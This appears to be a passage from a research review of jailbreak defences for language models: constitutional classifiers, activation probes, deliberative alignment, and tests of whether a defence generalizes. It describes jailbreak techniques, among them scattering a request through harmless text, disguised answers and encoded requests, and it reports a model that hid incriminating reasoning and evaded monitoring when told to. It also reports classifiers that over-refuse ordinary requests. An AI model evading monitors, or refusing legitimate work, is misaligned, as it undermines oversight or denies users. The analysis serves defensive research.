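The classifier is usually a language model too, so both accounts apply to it. An odd string might make it err, as the perturbation account describes. If the developer has told a chat model to act as a strict reviewer, that reviewer is a persona, and the text under review might make the model abandon it. A model fine-tuned to output only a score has less opportunity to play a role, but a misleading story could still change how it interprets a passage.

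How exposed a classifier is depends on what it reads.

| What the classifier reads | Who controls it | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The attacker | Odd strings, misleading stories, and harm that appears only in the answer |
| The answer | The guarded model, under the attacker's influence | Answers in a disguise that only the request explains |
| The request and answer together | Both | Odd strings and misleading stories, though disguises are easier to see through |
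| The guarded model's activations | The guarded model, under the attacker's influence | Attacks that also change how the model represents the harm |

Reading only the answer gives the best protection against misleading context because it leaves out the attacker's story. But the answer may be impossible to understand without that story. Anthropic encountered this problem between the first and second versions of its classifiers.

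### Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a constitution, a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals. They had a model without safety training write requests and answers for these categories, then multiplied the examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques. They also had a model invent new attacks and added a pool of harmless text.

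They trained two classifiers on this material, one that reads the request and one that reads the answer as the model writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate gets too high.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a field. It offered up to $15,000 for answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it unusable as a product.

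The most successful reports mostly exploited the automated grader, either by turning the question into a more innocent one or by producing very long answers that happened to earn points. Many-shot jailbreaking and a well-known role-play prompt both work on unguarded models but were not among the successful attacks, as one would expect with a defense that doesn't depend on how an attack works.

Most of the prototype's blocking, though, came from the classifier that reads the request. On a random sample of the testers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against safety training alone. Adding the request classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The request classifier reads the attacker's own text, so it is the more exposed to attack of the two under either account of jailbreaks.

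Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less compute and had a longer list of permitted content. They tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training examples, including some designed to get past classifiers. The jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. They chose the classifier thresholds partly by performance on their collection of jailbreaks, so the measured success rate may be slightly too low.

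This is some of the best evidence that a defense can generalize to new kinds of attack. By contrast, when Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on successful attacks in preliminary experiments, the improvement didn't reliably carry over even from ordinary text to code. The classifiers cover only the subjects listed in the constitution, however, so a chemical-weapons classifier would let the stop sign question through whatever form it took.

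An imperfect defense of this kind can still be useful, because building a weapon takes many steps. The best tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If someone had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a model of this type as an illustration, but real steps are neither independent nor equally hard.

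### Reading the whole exchange

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could get a request past the request classifier by scattering pieces of it through harmless material. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that the answer alone looked innocent. These attacks also make the model less accurate. In one test, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on difficult science questions, but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

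In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. They then saved compute by putting a less intensive check in front of it. The table compares the four systems they tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

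| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
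| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A simple calculation explains the drop in compute. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit per exchange, the small classifier uses about a third of a unit and passes about 10% of traffic to the larger one, for a total of about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much.

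The improvement in safety is less certain because the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The guarded models also differed, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. Still, no one found a universal jailbreak for the last system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attack.

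The probe reads the guarded model's own activations as it writes. Training it raises a problem that affects any check on unfinished text. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% estimate throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ), summed over all tokens s

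where z is the probe's score, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ sets how sharply the weights differ. With τ at 1 and scores of −4, −4 and 2, the last token gets over 99% of the weight. The probe can thus rate the opening as harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on any confident false alarm.

A jailbreak disturbs the guarded model, so it may also impair a probe on that model. Earlier results are mixed. The harm signal that *HARC* found in role-plays comes late, but early enough for a probe that can cut the answer off. The gradual conversations that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, however, could hide the harm from a probe too. The jailbreak doesn't disturb the external classifier in the same way, which may be why the classifier and the probe work well together. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed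 less with the classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and that combining the probe and the classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone.

Specialists outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

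### Reasoning about a written policy

A model can also act as its own judge. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to train models to recall the company's safety policy and reason about it before they answer. Earlier methods used such policies to label good and bad answers, and the model had to infer the rules from the labels.

OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then put the relevant policy in the system prompt, collected reasoning and answers that referred to the policy, and removed the policy from the prompts. Fine-tuning on this material taught the model the policy's content and how to apply it. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward responses that a second model, given the policy, judged to be good.

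The resulting model, o1, was better at refusing jailbreaks than GPT-4o and two competitors' models, and it refused fewer harmless requests. In one example, a user encoded a request for help hiding from the police and told the model not to write out the decoded text. The model decoded it in its private reasoning, recognized the trick and refused. Such encodings had worked in 2023 because safety training didn't cover them, but a policy written in plain language applies to whatever text the model has decoded.

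If the perturbation account is right, reasoning should also help against suffixes. A suffix acts mainly on the tokens just before the model starts to write, and a reasoning model writes its reasoning first. To work, the suffix would have to distort all of that reasoning, including any restatement of the request in plain words. A suffix made for a model that answers immediately should rarely do this.

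On the persona account, deliberation should protect against role-play only as far as the reasoning stays in the Assistant's voice. If the Assistant thinks the request over before writing the vandal's lines, it can apply the policy first. But if the role extends into the reasoning, the vandal may recall the policy and ignore it. OpenAI's summary results don't test this, because they pool different kinds of jailbreak. A later paper, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), attributes unsafe behavior in deliberatively aligned models to the base model and uses that attribution to make their answers safer. This fits the idea that characters from pre-training remain after later training, but a base model could also pass on unsafe habits that belong to no character.

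Neither account predicts that reasoning will expose a plausible lie. A model can't check whether a user really maintains road signs. But a model that reasons about a policy can consider the context, so it may help an honest sign-maintenance worker whom a model trained to ignore the context would refuse.

Others have adopted the approach for open models. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues built a set of just 1,000 safety examples with reasoning based on written policies.

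Developers can also have a classifier read the model's reasoning, but this check may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its reasoning text better than its predecessor and includes less incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

### Safeguards on the newest models

Developers now combine these methods. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes trained refusals, classifiers that read text or activations, and later reviews of accounts for signs of misuse. On the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques, which change the model itself rather than the classifiers around it. The company also reruns every jailbreak found in earlier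 testing, which shows whether old fixes still work but provides little evidence about new attacks.

Anthropic relies heavily on what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to block many requests that are probably harmless, so an attack has to make a harmful request look very safe to get through. The margin helps against both odd strings and misleading stories, but it also blocks legitimate users' requests.

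In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the technique had only intruded into the safety margin, because weaker models could produce the same results. A retrained classifier now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure is evidence that the classifier blocks this one known technique, but not that it would block others.

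Better training data can help a classifier block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and redirected them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a more detailed constitution and retraining cut these redirections by about 85%, while the classifier still generally caught harmful requests. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

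Outside testers find large differences between companies. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

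The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* had already found weaknesses in every system tested and a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models. The government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on two years of this testing, Davies links resistance mainly to how much a developer invests in safeguards and only weakly to how capable the model is. If so, a more capable model won't automatically interpret odd inputs better or have a more coherent Assistant persona.

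### What a fair test of generalization requires

A defense can pass a test for reasons that won't carry over to other attacks. Ruling out those reasons requires several kinds of test.

| Test set | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| New attacks from families used in training | The defense recognizes particular prompts |
| Whole families kept out of training | It recognizes familiar formats |
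| Adaptive attacks | It depends on attackers not knowing about it |
| The same attacks under several personas | It works mainly in the default setting |
| Harmless role-play | It blocks the format whether or not there is any harm |

Excluding a whole family of attacks from training is a stricter test than excluding individual prompts. Cunningham and colleagues evaluated their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work they had never trained on. But two testers can think of the same technique, so some of those exchanges may use techniques that were in the training data. Sharma and colleagues tested on techniques absent from training, which is better evidence of generalization. To compare the perturbation and persona accounts, researchers would need to train a defense only on suffixes and test it on role-plays, then do the reverse.

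Adaptive attacks matter most for a defense that many people will use, because attackers can study it. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that many published defenses failed against attacks tailored to them.

Success rates also vary with the model's persona, so a test that uses only the default system prompt may miss the settings where the defense is weakest. To test a classifier that reads the whole conversation, researchers should vary the persona and keep the harmful answer identical. A change in the score would then show that the context influenced the classifier.

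Harmless role-play needs its own test because a defense can wrongly block many of a small group's requests while barely changing the average refusal rate. For example, if one conversation in 1,000 involves playing a villain and a classifier wrongly blocks 30% of these, overall refusals rise by only 0.03 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues saw a similar effect with chemistry, where false alarms increased more than in general traffic. The same test would suit activation capping.

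Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), a safety index launched in December, scores models on harmful requests and harmless ones of the same type, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. It tests commercial models through their developers' services but runs open models without safety classifiers. Leaving out the classifiers is realistic, since anyone who downloads an open model can do the same. But a gap between a commercial and an open model may come from the classifiers, the model's training or both. A study of generalization should test the model with and without each defense layer.

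Researchers also have to allow for attackers who try repeatedly. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance of getting help with chemical weapons in one attempt at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 51% for Astra and 95% for Neon. Real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to work, so a test should report how the chance of success grows with the attacker's effort.

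Finally, a test has to define what counts as a successful jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that when someone claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release, Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since worked with its partners to propose a draft severity scale, which scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The number of tasks bears most directly on generalization. A defense might leave dozens of narrow jailbreaks and no universal one, or the reverse, and the attack success rate could be the same in both cases.
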